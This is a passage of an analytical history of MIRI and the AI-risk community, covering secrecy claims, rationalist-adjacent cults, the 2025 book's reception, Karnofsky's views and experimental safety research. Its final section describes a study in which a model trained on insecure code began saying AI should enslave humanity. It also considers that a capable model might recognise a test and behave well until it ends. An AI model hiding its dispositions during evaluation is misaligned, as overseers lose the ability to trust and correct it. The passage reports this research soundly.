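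Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2021 she published a long account on Less Wrong, prompted by a former employee's description of Leverage Research, a separate organisation in the same social circle. She wrote that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, in case somebody had a secret project. People discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, because they thought it could bring AGI closer. When she disagreed, they tried hard to persuade her that she was endangering the world by talking openly. She had a psychotic episode in 2017, and she thought the atmosphere of secrecy and impending doom had contributed to it. She also claimed that most of what people found disturbing about Leverage had happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality too.

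Many commenters thought the comparison with Leverage was exaggerated. Scott Alexander argued that she had understated the influence of a group of friends around Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute who had become critical of it. Vassar disputed this, and Alexander amended his comment after talking to him. They agreed that several people in one part of the community had suffered psychosis at about the same time, but disagreed about why.

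Taylor's claims about secrecy are the easiest to accept, because MIRI had described much the same thing. In his 2018 announcement, Soares mentioned the closed rooms and researchers who were afraid of their own ideas. He presented secrecy as a relief from that fear, while Taylor experienced it as part of the cause. Both accounts could be true of different people. Her claim about what caused her illness is much harder to assess, because she had friends, beliefs and pressures outside her job, and nobody can know whether she would have become ill without MIRI.

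The most useful later work on insularity concerns the wider community. In 2025 Ozy Brennan, a writer in that community, asked in the magazine *Asterisk* why it had produced several small groups that resembled cults. The most notorious were the Zizians, whom the American authorities have linked to several killings. Brennan interviewed people who had been in or near such groups, and blamed a combination of isolation, a belief that the fate of the world was at stake, and long hours spent analysing each other's minds. Groups whose members had practical work and outside friends tended to come to less harm.

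Yudkowsky's writing helped to attract the Zizians to one another and taught them that most experts were wrong about the most important subject in the world, a lesson Hanson had warned about in 2009. None of this shows that MIRI ran a cult, and the Zizians were hostile to it and had protested against it in 2019. An organisation is less responsible for its readers than for its staff, though MIRI counted creating this community among its achievements.

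### The reception of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, became a bestseller in September 2025. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute lacked impressive supporters, but the book carried praise from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known computer security experts. In 2012 the institute would have struggled to get either of them to recommend its work, though they may not have accepted the claim in the book's title.

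Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. The *Guardian* took its warning seriously, while the *New York Times* ran a scornful review that called it tiresome to read. The more interesting criticism came from people who also worry about AI. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, wrote that the argument still seemed to need a sudden leap in ability, which the book hardly defended. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar complaint. Hanson had raised this objection in 2008 and Goertzel in 2010, and it had grown stronger since then because AI had improved through a series of models that people could study.

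Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their argument does not depend on speed. They say that however gradual progress is, some machine will be the first that could kill everyone if it tried, and all earlier tests will have been on machines that could not. This is the 2013 argument about the two barrels. It is a good reason to doubt that tests will be enough, but it does not justify near certainty that they will fail, because tests should reveal more the more closely the last safe machine resembles the first dangerous one.

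*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superintelligence first, because nobody knows how to give it the builder's values. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard much the same in 2003, in their dispute over who should control AI. He thought then that his own team might learn how to do it, but he now applies the argument to everyone.

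### Karnofsky's changes of mind

In 2016 Karnofsky listed AI risk among three major subjects on which he had changed his mind. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying but hadn't taken the time to explain them. Kruel had drawn the same inference from experts' silence in 2010. Karnofsky had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a likely candidate for one of these reasons. As he got to know AI researchers and saw how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he concluded that no such reasons existed.

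Karnofsky then spent much of his career on the subject. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and he sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. That year he began a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. He put the chance of AI transforming the world by 2060 at about 50%. In 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its safety policies. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's co-founder and president, so his opinion of it is not detached.

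Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger of AI, but only partly about MIRI. He took part in the review that found its research unimpressive. In 2023 he argued that humanity might avoid disaster without any great breakthrough if AI companies took fairly ordinary precautions and had some luck, an outcome MIRI's leaders thought extremely unlikely. He had come to share their fear but not their belief that only a deep theory could help, and he went to work for a company building the kind of AI they wanted to stop.

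### Safety by experiment

Most technical research on AI safety now consists of experiments on trained models, as Goertzel and Steinhardt had wanted. In January 2026, for example, *Nature* published a study in which Jan Betley and colleagues used about 6,000 examples to train an existing language model to supply code with security holes without warning the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers included statements such as that AI should enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when they repeated the training with requests that gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

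Nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people. The training examples fit more than one lesson, and the model learned a broader one than a programmer would have expected. Yudkowsky had described this problem to Hibbard in 2006 with his example of pictures of smiles, but neither of them could measure how often it would happen. Betley and his colleagues could, and they found a change in the training that prevented it, a result nobody derived from a theory of Friendliness.

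The experiment also had little in common with the situation that most worried Yudkowsky. The model answered questions in a laboratory, had no power over the people testing it, and did not try to hide what it had learned. A more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Researchers can look for that too, by comparing how a model acts when it seems to believe it is being watched and when it does not, but only with models that are still weak enough to study safely.
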